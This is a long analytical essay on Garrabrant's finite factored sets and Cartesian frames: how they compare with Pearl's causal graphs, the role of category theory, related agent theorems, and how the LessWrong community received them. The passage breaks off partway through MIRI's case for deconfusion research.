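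Two days earlier, Chris van Merwijk had asked what takes the place of Pearl's "do" operator, which distinguishes observing that something is true from making it true. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3, and the pavement gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. If we see that the pavement is wet, the probability of rain rises to 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. If we wet the pavement ourselves, it stays at 0.3. One reply was that factored sets have no "do", because "do" involves causally impossible worlds and a factored set contains only possible ones.

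That answer seems too strong for this example. A factored set for it has three factors: whether it rains, whether the pavement gets wet if it rains, and whether it gets wet if it doesn't. Setting both pavement factors to "wet" and leaving rain alone gives 30 per cent, the same result as "do". Variables that have no factors of their own are harder to set. For example, there are many ways to make the average of several thermometers equal 20 degrees, and the factored set doesn't determine which one to use. Garrabrant's later essay on counterfactable events addresses this problem by replacing a vague event with a more specific one, but it doesn't give a general rule.

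*Do factored sets elucidate anything about how to update everyday beliefs?* (2021), which received one comment, asks whether factored sets can match another practical strength of Pearl's theory, its guidance on updating beliefs. In a causal graph, one can update on evidence by passing messages between neighbouring variables according to precise rules, and anyone who departs from the results becomes incoherent.

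J Bostock tried to connect factored sets to Bayes nets, which are causal graphs that represent probability distributions. *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* (2024) starts from diagrams that show which variables share factors. Bostock had hoped to match each diagram with one graph, but had to match it with a set of graphs because more than one can fit equally well. For instance, if two variables share a factor, the arrow between them can point in either direction.

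Translating from one kind of diagram to the other and back can lose information. In *Finite Factored Sets to Bayes Nets Part 2* (2024), a set of graphs that includes 1 → 2 ← 3 and 2 → 3 ← 1 corresponds to a diagram in which only variables 2 and 3 share a factor. That diagram corresponds to a larger set, which also contains the plain graphs 2 → 3 and 3 → 2. Bostock's result relates the two kinds of diagram but doesn't give a procedure for finding either from data, so it has no running time.

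The construction by Garrabrant and colleagues can turn any causal graph into a factored space, but the result can be huge. Each variable needs a separate factor for every combination of values of its direct causes, so a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 factors. Replacing causal graphs with factored spaces in practical software would require a more compact way to store the factors.

### Learned features and neural networks

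Rohin Shah (2021), a researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Using finite factored sets for causal and temporal inference*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, that finite factored sets are relevant to machine learning. He attributed much of the power of deep learning to networks learning useful features for themselves, whereas existing theories of causal inference assume that the features are already given. Factored sets can describe different ways of dividing the same outcomes into features and still support causal inference.

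Shah's example is a menu with chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, sprite and strawberry sorbet. You can factor it by type of food (drink, dessert or savoury) and temperature, or by first letter and number of words. Either pair of properties identifies every item. The first pair is more useful for deciding what to serve in a glass. If diners chose type and temperature independently, a record of their orders would also favour the first pair, because first letter and number of words would then be independent only by coincidence.

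Real diners may prefer hot food with cold drinks, though, and then type and temperature are dependent as well. Sensible features are often correlated. For example, photographs of cows tend to contain grass, but "cow" and "grass" are still better concepts than a statistically independent mixture of the two. A factored set can represent such a correlation by giving both features a common factor, but then searching for an independent pair no longer finds them.

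In a neural network, the input determines the features, which usually leave out some information, whereas in a factored set the features together must determine the outcome. Shah suggests treating a network's features as a subset of the full collection. On applying the theory to learned features, Shah wrote that "we actually haven't done that yet", apart from a few small examples of causal inference.

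The closest established field is causal representation learning, the study of how to recover causal variables from raw data such as image pixels. David Reber asked about the connection in *Using Finite Factored Sets for Causal Representation Learning?* (2023), prompted by Garrabrant's remark that the words "given a collection of variables" hide much of the work in Pearl's method. The post does not propose an algorithm, and it drew three comments.

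Almost two years later, Garrabrant and colleagues cited the same field as motivation. An object's position is a function of the pixels, so a theory that handles deterministic functions should suit the problem. They also mentioned an interest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, but said they did not develop it. Other researchers had already used causal abstraction, the rival approach that uses a separate causal model for each level of detail, to interpret networks.

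The size of the problem helps explain why nobody has simply tried it. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and every partition of that set is a variable. A workable method would have to search a much smaller family of variables, perhaps the features that some network can compute, and would need a new argument for why the true factors should be in that family.

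Shah was blunter about Cartesian frames, warning readers not to expect a result that tells us how to find agents in a neural network by looking at it. The definitions support this warning. A trained network with fixed weights has, in one sense, only one option, to compute what it computes. Its frame has one row, so it trivially observes everything and controls nothing. Shah suggested treating the network as if it chose its own parameters, so that it observes its inputs because its behaviour can depend on them in any way. That is closer to what we mean by observing, but a network of limited size still cannot carry out every conditional policy, which the strict definition requires. On either reading, we choose the network's options ourselves rather than deriving them from its weights.

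### Theorems about trained agents

Other theorists have proved results that apply to any agent that performs well enough. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues consider an agent that receives goals and acts in an environment it can fully observe. They prove that if its chance of success on every goal in a sufficiently varied family is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance, then its policy contains an accurate model of how actions change the environment. They also prove that this model can be extracted from the agent's choices.

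In a simplified example, pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. We offer the agent a choice between two goals for the next 100 presses: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A capable agent picks the likelier goal. If we raise k and the agent switches goals at around 30, it is acting as if the probability were about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but this matters less in longer tasks. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the error of the original estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require, so halving the error requires quadrupling n. The 2026 paper also extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough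 information to recover a model.

*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a related theorem that requires good performance only on average. Suppose two situations look the same now but have different pasts, and an outcome has probability 0.9 after one past and 0.1 after the other. An agent that remembers which past occurred can bet correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the situations are equally common, an agent that has forgotten is right only half the time, a loss of 40 percentage points. An agent that loses only 4 points on average can therefore confuse the two situations at most a tenth of the time. Nayebi sees such results as a way to learn about an unfamiliar agent's internals from behavioural tests alone. One limit is that success on one-step goals does not imply a world model, since a thermostat can achieve such goals without one.

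These theorems have two features that Garrabrant's frameworks lack. They start from performance, which one can measure in a trained agent without first deciding what its options or factors are. They also allow for error, since an agent that falls slightly short of the best possible performance still yields an approximate model, with a bound on the model's error. In a factored set, two variables are either orthogonal or not, and the theory has no comparable account of what follows when they are almost independent. Cartesian frames include neither probability nor a measure of success, so they cannot express the claim that an agent does nearly as well as possible.

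The newer theorems assume much of what Garrabrant was trying to explain. Richens and colleagues take the agent, its actions and the states of the environment as given. The model they recover describes those states, so if the states are arrays of pixels, it is a model of pixels. They show that the policy contains this information, but not where a network stores it or which concepts the network uses to represent it.

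The same is true of a result that is closer to Garrabrant's subject. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep performing well when somebody changes the mechanisms around them. Such an agent's responses to the changes are enough to recover an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its goals, and the model becomes exact as the agent's performance becomes perfect. But the theorem concerns causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for decisions and goals. Somebody has to choose the variables in the diagram first, so Garrabrant's complaint about Pearl applies equally to this theorem.

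## Does the category theory do any work?

Garrabrant's sequence on Cartesian frames relies heavily on category theory, though the basic definitions need only a matrix. He presented finite factored sets as combinatorics. He said that a better version of his talk might have been category theory, but neither his proof of the fundamental theorem nor Mayer's uses any. Whether the category theory was worth using is therefore mostly a question about frames.

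### Maps between frames and ways of combining them

A morphism translates the first agent's options forwards with a function g and the second environment's options backwards with a function h. For every agent option a and environment option f, both routes must lead to the same world:

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f,

where · and ⋆ are the functions that give the resulting world in the first and the second frame.

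One of the two umbrella agents chooses blindly, and the other can see the weather. Sending "umbrella" to "umbrella", "none" to "none" and each kind of weather to itself gives a morphism from the blind agent's frame to the other agent's frame. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant 2020) proves that if there is a morphism from C to D, the agent of D can guarantee everything that the agent of C can. The agent that sees the weather can guarantee that its umbrella choice matches the weather and the blind agent can't, so there is no morphism in the opposite direction.

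Garrabrant therefore reads a morphism as showing that the second agent is at least as strong as the first. But he points out that "stronger" can mean having more options or facing fewer environments, and a morphism doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose that a deal happens only if the agent and the environment both offer a hand. Morphisms run both ways between this frame and one with a single option, a single environment and no deal, though the two frames are clearly not equivalent. We can get from the larger frame to the smaller one if the agent commits to keeping its hand down, which weakens the agent by removing an option, or if the environment does, which leaves the agent facing fewer environments. Garrabrant also knows of no efficient general way to tell whether a morphism exists between two frames, and conjectures that the problem may be NP-complete.

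The main operations on frames are easiest to understand by asking who chooses what.

| Operation | Interpretation | Agent's options | Environment's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | Agent and environment swap places | Those of the old environment | Those of the old agent |
| Sum | The agent chooses which of two games to play | An option from either game | A reply for each game |
| Product | The environment chooses which game to play | A plan for each game | An option from either game |
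| Tensor | Two agents act as a team | One option for each member | Every way of fitting each member into the other's environment |

The tensor is the least obvious of these. In *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant explains it using the example of a vote. Jack, Kate and Luke each vote for or against a party, and a possible world is a list of who voted for it. In Jack's frame, he has two options and his environment has four, one for each way the others can vote. Kate's frame has the same structure, with her as the agent.

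To make Jack and Kate a team, we define each of the team's environments as a pair of assignments. One assigns one of Jack's environments to each of Kate's votes, and the other assigns one of Kate's environments to each of Jack's votes. The two must produce the same world for every combination of their votes. Only two of the 256 possible pairs meet this condition. Luke votes for the party in one and against it in the other, so the team's environment consists only of Luke's vote, as it should.

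If the majority decides and we record only whether the party happens, the tensor has six environments instead of two. Jack's and Kate's frames then no longer contain the voting rule, so the tensor allows every rule compatible with both. In some of the six environments, Luke is a dictator. Garrabrant later introduced "sub-tensors" to leave out such spurious environments, but somebody has to decide which ones are spurious.

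The tensor also doesn't work for overlapping agents. If an agent controls anything, its tensor with itself has no environments, because the two copies could make contradictory choices. Garrabrant hoped frames would handle overlapping agents, among other cases, better than game theory does, but he needed the separate notion of a subagent for them.

### Observation as a product

If we assume that it rains, the umbrella agent has two options and the environment has one, so the frame is a single column containing ur and nr. If we assume sun, the column contains us and ns. In his slides, Garrabrant takes the product of these two frames. The agent now needs a plan for each kind of weather, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 options, and the environment has 1 + 1 = 2.

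| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella in rain, umbrella in sun | ur | us |
| umbrella in rain, none in sun | ur | ns |
| none in rain, umbrella in sun | nr | us |
| none in rain, none in sun | nr | ns |

Apart from the order of the rows, this is the frame of the agent that can see the weather. The sum of the same two columns instead has four options and only one environment, so its agent chooses the weather as well as the umbrella.

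Garrabrant turns the example into a definition. An agent observes a property S if its frame is equivalent to the product of a frame whose worlds all have S and a frame whose worlds all lack it. (Two frames are equivalent if they become the same once we merge identical rows and columns.) To apply the test, we make one frame by assuming S and another by assuming its opposite, take their product, and check whether it is equivalent to the original frame.

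Both umbrella agents split into the same two pieces. The agent that sees the weather starts with four options, but once we assume rain, its plans for sun make no difference, so the four options reduce to two. The product of the two pieces has four options, so it restores this agent but not the blind one, which started with two.

The elementary definition requires that for any options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option that amounts to "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". The product definition requires the same thing, because an option in the product is a pair of plans, one for the columns where S holds and one for the columns where it doesn't. The only other fact needed is the earlier result that if an agent observes S, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. A reader can therefore see that the two definitions agree without knowing any category theory.

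The product adds a picture of the observer as two agents, one promised rain and one promised sun. This gives a more intuitive proof that nothing is both observable and controllable. If an agent observes S, its frame is a product of a piece inside S and a piece outside S. If the agent could also guarantee S, it would have to do so even in environments from the piece outside S, where no world is in S, so that piece would have to contain no environments. If the agent could also prevent S, the piece inside S would have to contain none either, leaving no environments at all.

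Garrabrant calls the resulting theorem slightly stronger than the original, which assumed at least one environment. Up to equivalence, the new version covers only one more frame, the one with no options and no environments.

Other proofs become short in the new language, but many were short already. For example, an agent can guarantee S in a product exactly when it can guarantee S in each of the two frames being combined. Garrabrant derives this from the category-theoretic definition of a product. It also follows directly from the matrices, because each row of the product is a row of the first frame followed by a row of the second, so it lies inside S exactly when both of those rows do.

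Short proofs can also contain mistakes. Garrabrant originally claimed that what an agent controls in a sum is whatever it controls in either of the two frames, and gave the proof as "trivial". Ramana Kumar found a counterexample with two possible worlds, x and y. The agent can guarantee only x in one frame and only y in the other, so it doesn't control which world comes about in either frame. In the sum it does, because it can choose between the frames. Garrabrant deleted the claim, and nothing else seems to have depended on it.

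### Eight definitions of observability

Near the end of the sequence, Garrabrant gives eight definitions of what it means to observe the answer to a question with finitely many possible answers, and argues that they are equivalent. Two are elementary and require the agent to have every conditional policy. The other six form three pairs, each with a general definition and one that shows how to construct the pieces.

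- **Product.** The agent splits into several agents, each with a promise about what the answer will be.
- **Tensor.** The agent is a team, and each member can affect the world only if the answer is the one it is responsible for.
- **Internalising and externalising.** We give the agent control over the answer and then hand that control back to the environment. If the agent could observe the answer, this returns the original frame.

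The last of these works oddly for the blind umbrella agent. If we let the agent choose the weather, it has four options, one for each world. If we then return the weather to the environment, the agent can still make its umbrella depend on the weather. It couldn't do that originally, so the original frame fails the test.

The tensor definition seems to be the most valuable. It describes the agent that sees the weather as a team of two, one of whom decides about the umbrella when it rains and has no influence when it is sunny, while the other does the reverse. Garrabrant links this to a distinction in decision theory. An "updateful" agent that sees rain acts as if sunny worlds did not exist, as in the product definition, while an "updateless" agent still considers them but treats itself as the part of a larger plan that matters only in rain. Because the two definitions are equivalent, these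 views agree when observation is perfect.

Garrabrant prefers the tensor version, although it is more complicated, because he expects it to extend better to imperfect observation. Suppose the window is dirty and the agent occasionally mistakes sun for rain. The team member responsible for rain then has a small effect on sunny worlds. The tensor version can easily describe this effect, but the product version leaves those worlds out. Garrabrant doesn't turn this into a definition of approximate observation, so the advantage is only a plausible suggestion.

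The idea carried over to factored sets, though. There too, an agent can observe a fact only if its choice splits into parts that each matter for only one way the fact could turn out, and that definition needs no category theory. The elementary definition, which lists conditional policies, suggests such a split much less strongly.

The equivalence proofs also needed repairs. A reader checking them formally showed that one step treated two frames as isomorphic although their agents had different numbers of options. With help from Rohin Shah, the reader proved the weaker equivalence that the proof needed. The longest proof contained a false equation, which Shah also helped to fix. Two of the definitions conflict for the frame with no options and no environments, so they need an exception for it. These were all problems with details, and the main result still holds.

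### Subagents

For subagents, the categorical definition is much further from ordinary intuition. It uses a special frame with only one environment and one option for each world, so the agent picks the world. A morphism from a frame C to this special frame amounts to fixing one of C's environments, because each of C's options then leads to a definite world. The agent of C is a subagent of the agent of D if every such morphism can be written as a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to the special frame.

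In the earlier example of a firm whose finance department can borrow only if the price is high, one environment for the sales department is a weak market in which finance will borrow if it can. To pass through the firm, we first translate "high price" into "high price and borrow" and "low price" into "low price and don't borrow", both of which are options for the firm. We then fix the weak market. The sales department is a subagent of the firm because we can do this for each of its environments.

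In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes this definition as "optimized for elegance" and gives two others. Under the one meant to be easiest to understand, the subagent plays a game whose outcomes are the larger agent's options. A firm's sales department, for instance, plays a game with finance that determines what the firm does. The third definition, meant to be convenient in proofs, requires every environment of the subagent to be the translation, under some morphism, of an environment of the larger agent.

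The elegant definition makes it easy to prove that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent, since a path can pass through two frames as well as one. The result is also unsurprising under the second definition. If a manager helps decide what the sales department does, and the department helps decide what the firm does, then the manager helps decide what the firm does.

Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that every subagent relation combines commitment and team membership without using the elegant definition. They use the definition in terms of games and the idea of giving up options instead. Their paper for philosophers mostly uses matrices and puts the details of the category theory in an appendix. In its conclusion, they left open, as of 2021, how far a purely categorical foundation would simplify the proofs.

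Readers can find it hard to keep track of the many definitions. One reader, working through the post on tensors, wished for a single place to look up the special frames and their symbols, and somebody then compiled *Cartesian Frames Definitions*. The list includes three definitions of a subagent, five of a subagent that arises from commitment, and six of a subagent that belongs to a team.

### What was already known about Chu spaces

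Garrabrant says his posts on morphisms, sums, products and equivalence mostly contain standard facts about Chu spaces. The material on duality and the tensor is also mostly standard. With these operations, the frames over a given set of worlds form a "star-autonomous category", a kind of structure Michael Barr studied systematically in 1979. Garrabrant took most of his notation for the operations from linear logic.

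Because Garrabrant borrowed a finished theory, he got some operations he had little use for. One is "par", the dual of the tensor. It gives a trivial result whenever any fact about the world is settled outside both agents, as almost always happens in realistic examples. He expected to use it rarely and included it for completeness.

The definitions of control and observation were new as a theory of agents, though game theorists already had a notion much like ensuring a property. The theorem that control and observation exclude each other, the eight definitions, and the treatment of time were also new. Garrabrant and his co-authors single out subagents as a novel contribution. These results all concern concepts that Garrabrant introduced. None seems to settle a question that people studying Chu spaces had already asked, so their value depends on whether the concepts are good.

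### Shah's test

In his 2020 summary of the sequence, Rohin Shah applied a test he uses for foundational theories, which is whether someone can explain the key results without esoteric mathematical notation. He thought frames did very well. He hadn't read most of the proofs, but he could reconstruct arguments that convinced him of many of the theorems, though less firmly than proofs would. The general definition of a subagent failed the test, and he left it out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive. He did explain the two special kinds, commitment and team membership, and since every subagent relation combines these, his readers missed little.

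One conclusion is that the category-theoretic notation is unnecessary. Another reader of the sequence kept translating it into rows and columns and tried to rederive most of the properties in that form. The umbrella example supports this view, because anyone who understands the four-row matrix understands why its agent observes rain, even if they have never heard of a categorical product.

But Shah's test measures how easy a result is to explain, and an easily explained result may still have been hard to find. Garrabrant took operations that already existed and asked what each would mean for an agent. This gave him the tensor, and with it the view of an observer as a team whose members each act in only some of the possible worlds. He might have found that idea another way, and he doesn't recount how he arrived at each definition. Still, this is the clearest case where category theory seems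 to have contributed a concept as well as a shorter proof.

The sequence also tests only part of what category theory could do here. In *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant writes that he is leaving out connections to larger topics in category theory because he has limited time and limited familiarity with the field, not because the connections are unimportant. A specialist might get more out of the same material.

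No category theorist seems to have published an assessment of Cartesian frames, and critics of applied category theory do not seem to have discussed them. The comments on the posts are mostly questions and corrections to proofs. The nearest thing to an expert review is the criticism of Armstrong's generalised models over whether his maps between models captured what he wanted them to. A reviewer could ask the same about Garrabrant's morphisms, which are supposed to compare the strength of agents but do not distinguish a commitment by the agent from a promise by the environment.

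## Who took the frameworks up, and who continued the work

Both frameworks were popular on LessWrong, but few readers went on to work with them. Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote ten of the 29 posts that LessWrong lists under finite factored sets. Since the end of 2021, only two other people, Matthias Mayer and J Bostock, have written more than one of these posts. Cartesian frames have attracted even less sustained work.

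### Votes and reviews on LessWrong

LessWrong's moderators promote a small number of posts by "curating" them, and they curated the introductions to both frameworks. The moderator who curated the introduction to Cartesian frames thought the framework handled the confusions of embedded agency far better than the usual input-output model, and expected the sequence to become an all-time favourite. But the moderator wrote this within three days of the first post, before most of the sequence had appeared, and admitted to hurrying so that people would hear about Garrabrant's first talk in time. In the notice for factored sets, the moderator called them a real improvement on Pearl's approach, as far as the moderator understood them. Both notices are good evidence of early excitement, but they were written before anyone had had time to try the frameworks on a problem.

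Garrabrant made some effort to find users. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* he offered two hours of talks and discussion on each of four Sundays. Alex Appel, who later extended factored sets to some infinite sets, ran a reading group. One reader turned the whole sequence into a printable document, and another encoded a basic example in Avalog, an experimental theorem prover.

LessWrong has run an annual review each December since 2018, in which readers decide which posts from an earlier year have held up. The review narrows thousands of posts to about 50.

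Readers nominated 452 posts for the 2021 Review. The 149 that received at least one review went to a final vote, in which 238 people took part. *Finite Factored Sets* came 24th (*Voting Results for the 2021 Review* lists it as number 23 because it counts from zero). It finished just ahead of *Selection Theorems* (25th) and well ahead of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (51st), which present two other theoretical approaches to agents. *Saving Time*, Garrabrant's essay on why he wanted a theory like factored sets, came 59th. The vote also covered posts on unrelated subjects, such as a guide to signing up for cryonics (14th) and a post about making vaccine (15th), so voters weren't choosing between research programmes.

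Cartesian frames seem to have come closer to missing selection in the 2020 review. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, 211 people voted on 121 finalists from that year. After a preliminary vote, Pace, in *Ben Pace's Controversial Picks for the 2020 Review*, treated the top 43 posts as having passed and argued for 15 that he considered underrated. The introduction to Cartesian frames was one of the 15, which suggests that it had ranked below the top 43. But *Book Launch*, the 2023 announcement of a printed selection of 2020 posts, lists it among 43 essays. The introductions to both frameworks also appear in *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, a file of review winners in LessWrong's code. Cartesian frames therefore probably finished in roughly the top 50.

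Pace's +9 was an unusually strong vote, since he gave most of his other picks +4. The first few times he read the mathematics he "didn't get the idea at all", and it made sense only after he had seen some examples and thought about them. He mainly gained a new way of looking at the constraints in his own life. He was hopeful about agent foundations as a whole, but called it a "pipe-dream at the minute" as a tool for aligning AI. He thought it deserved resources whenever it gained traction.

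The 2020 review also invited readers to donate in support of posts they had found valuable. Three donors explained their choices in the comments, and Cartesian frames were not among the twelve posts they named between them. One of the three chose posts that had changed their plans in some important way, and gave $50 for an article on indoor lighting because it had led them to buy a lot of lamps. Three people are too few to prove anything, but their comments give reasons for valuing a post, which votes do not.

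### Posts since 2021

The posts on LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page, as it stood in July 2026, divide up as follows.

| Year | By Garrabrant, alone or jointly | By others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 2022 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2023 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2026, to July | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the posts date from the first year. Garrabrant's last post, on counterfactable events, is from November 2022. The number of posts recovered slightly in 2023, mostly because Mayer wrote four of that year's six. Mayer wrote another in 2025. Two of the ten posts since the start of 2023, *Pythia* and a compilation on boundaries and AI safety, seem from their titles to be mainly about something else.

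Comments fell off more sharply than posts did. Garrabrant's introductory talk drew 97 comments, while his six later posts setting out the definitions, proofs and applications drew 21 in total. Mayer's five posts, which announce most of the theory's later theorems, drew five in total. People did read these posts, since they voted for them, and Mayer's reformulation of the theory has 79 points. But when a proof attracts no questions or corrections, probably few of its readers are trying to build on it.

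Interest in Cartesian frames faded at a similar rate. Only nine of the 56 pages and comments that link to the introduction date from 2023 or later. Three of those nine are about boundaries, which Andrew Critch proposed in 2022 as an alternative way of separating an agent from its environment. A fourth announces the printed book.

Counting posts is a crude measure because it gives a short question the same weight as a paper that took years, and it misses private work. For instance, Ramana Kumar mentioned at a talk in 2021 that he was formalising factored sets in HOL, as he had already done with Cartesian frames, but no post title on the page mentions this work.

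### Making the frameworks easier to understand

Pace was not the only reader who needed examples. One commenter on Garrabrant's talk could not see how a variable's history given some event generalised its ordinary history. Daniel Filan soon published two worked examples of conditional orthogonality, the relation that depends on this definition, on consecutive days in July 2021. Both came just before Garrabrant's post on the subject and have more points (56 and 47, against 29 for Garrabrant's). Filan also interviewed Garrabrant about the theory at length for AXRP.

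Magdalena Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, from December 2022, is the most popular post on factored sets. It had 189 points in July 2026, against 157 for Garrabrant's original talk, and is about half as long. At one of the 2021 talks, which Rob Bensinger later published as an annotated transcript of *Finite Factored Sets*, Filan had asked whether the theory came with pictures, since he liked being able to look at causality. Causal graphs have an advantage here because they are already pictures, whereas Garrabrant's definition starts with a family of partitions.

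At the same talk, John Wentworth suggested an easier way to introduce a factored set, as a set with a coordinate system. Every point in ordinary space has exactly one triple of coordinates, and every triple picks out one point. Each coordinate also divides the space into planes, each made up of the points that share a value of that coordinate. Wentworth accepted that Garrabrant had good reasons for his own definition but thought newcomers should learn about the coordinates first. Mayer's later version of the theory, in which each element is a list with one value for each factor, takes much the same approach.

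Garrabrant and colleagues, including Wache, use this idea to draw a factored space as a box with one axis for each factor. For the four numbers from the earlier example, the box is just a square:

| | small | large |
|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 2 |
| odd | 1 | 3 |

In the picture, a vertical line separates small from large, and a horizontal line separates even from odd. The outer numbers, 0 and 3, lie on a diagonal, so no single straight line separates them from the inner ones. Whether a number is outer or inner therefore depends on both factors. Once we learn that a number is outer, only the diagonal is left, so we can infer its parity from its size.

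Rohin Shah was the main expositor of Cartesian frames. He gave a whole issue of his newsletter to the sequence, leaving out the category theory and explaining the ideas with everyday examples. One example concerns time, probably the hardest topic in the series. Alice plays White in a game of chess against Bob, and each option in her frame is a plan for the entire game. She knows Bob's first move when she chooses her second, but her plan as a whole cannot depend on his move, because her own first move came before it. By the strict definition, then, she does not observe Bob's first move.

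The solution is to make Alice's first move part of the environment. Her remaining options are plans for her later moves, which can all depend on Bob's first move, so she observes it in this new frame. We can represent the passage of time by repeating this after each move, which gives a sequence of frames. Each frame is a subagent of the one before, with Alice controlling less and observing more.

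Shah also reported that he had already liked the idea that observing a fact means being able to act differently depending on it, but that the sequence taught him this requires the environment to settle the fact completely, regardless of what the agent does. This is a second written record, after Pace's, of Cartesian frames changing how somebody thinks, though Shah's concerned a concept in AI safety rather than his own life.

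People who understand a framework do not always use it. One reader had thought about factored sets on and off for a year or two but kept returning to Pearl-style causal diagrams, and was not sure why. The reader's best guess was a dislike of combinatorics, the field Garrabrant trained in and opened his talk with. That may be part of the reason, but Garrabrant does not dislike combinatorics, and he still pictured a causal graph when he worked through one of his own examples.

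### Mathematicians, philosophers and statisticians

Garrabrant's choice of combinatorics affected the early discussion. Much of the audience chat in the annotated transcript is about how many factorizations a set has. One person asked why nearly all of these counts end in 1, and another asked whether they were related to the number of groups of a given size. Garrabrant thought not, except that the two agree for prime numbers. The audience's mathematical background varied widely. One attendee compared factorizations to the Dirichlet product of species, a specialised idea from combinatorics, while another asked what a bijection was. At least one attendee, Alex Ray, shared Garrabrant's main complaint about Pearl, saying that the choice of variables had always been the biggest problem with the method.

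Brendan Fong and David Spivak, two well-known applied category theorists, were among those who asked questions at Garrabrant's first talk on factored sets. Fong found it easy to think of partitions of a set but harder to think of factorizations, and asked if there were any tricks. Spivak asked whether factorizations of two sets give factorizations of their combinations. They give a factorization of the set of all pairs with one element from each set, because we can pool the factors, but this doesn't work if we put the two sets side by side, because their sizes then add instead of multiplying. For example, a set of four elements and a set of three make a set of seven, which has only the trivial factorization because seven is prime.

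These are a newcomer's questions, and neither mathematician wrote any of the posts on LessWrong's list. Garrabrant had hoped somebody would restate factored sets in terms of category theory. One reader of the talk tried, but was not sure that the result was fully categorical or that it was what Garrabrant had in mind.

People who infer causal graphs from data were another natural audience. One commenter on the talk proposed presenting the theory to readers used to Pearl as a graph with the factors on one side and the variables on the other. Garrabrant disagreed because he thought the graph seemed natural only by comparison with Pearl and stopped being useful once one was working inside the new theory. He said that in a long introduction for researchers in that field, he might start with graphs and then drop them. His draft paper mentioned Pearl mainly as motivation.

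*Factored Space Models*, which appeared three years later, is much closer to that introduction. It replaces much of the original vocabulary with terms a statistician would recognise. Partitions become random variables, factors become background variables, and orthogonality becomes structural independence. It also opens with the trouble causal graphs have with deterministic functions, a problem that already mattered to people who use such graphs. If the original presentation was what kept these researchers away, the 2024 paper should eventually attract more of them.

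The version of Cartesian frames that Garrabrant and his co-authors wrote for philosophers was also an attempt to reach a new audience, in decision theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence). Garrabrant's short announcement of that paper and the one on factored sets received 38 points and no comments on LessWrong. This is weak evidence of their reception elsewhere, since a philosopher or statistician who used either paper would have no particular reason to mention it on a forum.

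### The people who stayed

In his introduction to Cartesian frames, Garrabrant thanked twelve people by name for helpful conversations. At least three of them later contributed to factored sets. Appel worked on the infinite case, Bensinger edited the annotated transcript, and Sam Eisenstat co-authored the 2024 paper. Much of the later work therefore came from people who knew Garrabrant's ideas before he published them.

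Mayer and Wache are not among the twelve. The 2024 paper lists them and Garrabrant as equal contributors, and Mayer's theorems are by far the largest body of work on factored sets by anyone except Garrabrant. So Garrabrant found for factored sets the kind of collaborator he had asked for when he introduced Cartesian frames. He has found no such collaborator for the frames themselves, and neither of his co-authors on the philosophers' paper worked on *Factored Space Models*.

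The 2024 paper has six authors, four of whom (Garrabrant, Wache, Eisenstat and Mayer) give MIRI as an affiliation. Mayer also lists himself as independent, and Wache adds Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, which supports research on AI safety. The other two are Leon Lang, of the University of Amsterdam, and Holger Dell, of Goethe University Frankfurt and the IT University of Copenhagen. Although affiliations don't show who paid for the work or for how long, these show that the project was still centred at MIRI, where it began, three years after the first paper. Universities had by then become involved through Lang and Dell, and through Mayer's thesis at Bonn.

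### Why there were so few

The difficulty of the mathematics may be part of the explanation, and Pace's experience supports this, but it was probably not the main obstacle. Wache's post introduced factored sets clearly, in a shorter and more popular form, yet only ten posts followed in the next three years, half of them by Mayer. The timing was bad, because the post appeared less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when language models were beginning to take up much of the attention of people interested in AI safety. But most of the decline had already happened by then, from 15 posts in 2021 to only three in the first eleven months of 2022.

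The habits of people who already use causal graphs seem a better explanation. They can draw a few arrows and start reasoning at once, whereas with a factored set they first have to think about factors that may be hidden, and in simple cases the answer is usually the same. Factored sets have advantages when some variables are functions of others, but the best worked example of this, about thermometers, was not published until 2024. Before then, even a reader who admired the theory might have had no reason to switch.

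With Cartesian frames, the vague open questions and Garrabrant's early move to factored sets gave newcomers even less reason to join in.

The concentration of the work at MIRI probably mattered as well. Mayer took about two years, from the first forum post to the paper, to extend the fundamental theorem to infinite sets, and few people can spend that long on a theory without an employer or supervisor who values it. Factored sets did not have several independent groups that could continue the work if MIRI's priorities changed, and MIRI had already given up a line of research in 2020 because it considered the progress too slow.

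## Does clarifying concepts count as progress?

People who accept every theorem about Cartesian frames and finite factored sets can still disagree about whether the work was worth doing. They mostly disagree about whether clearer concepts are valuable before anyone can use them. Most of the published arguments are about agent foundations as a whole, and only a few people have judged Garrabrant's frameworks specifically, so an argument against the field may not apply to these frameworks.

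### The argument for deconfusion

MIRI's 2018 update makes the fullest case for this kind of research. Its main argument has roughly five premises:

1. People will eventually build AI systems that optimise the world with enormous force.
2. To direct such a system safely, developers will need precise concepts of things like "optimisation" and "aiming".
3. Nobody has these concepts yet. Soares admits that if someone pressed him to explain either word, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense.
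4. Developers can build such a system without the concepts. Evolution produced human intelligence with no model of what it was doing, and humans went on to invent birth control, although evolution had selected only for passing on genes.
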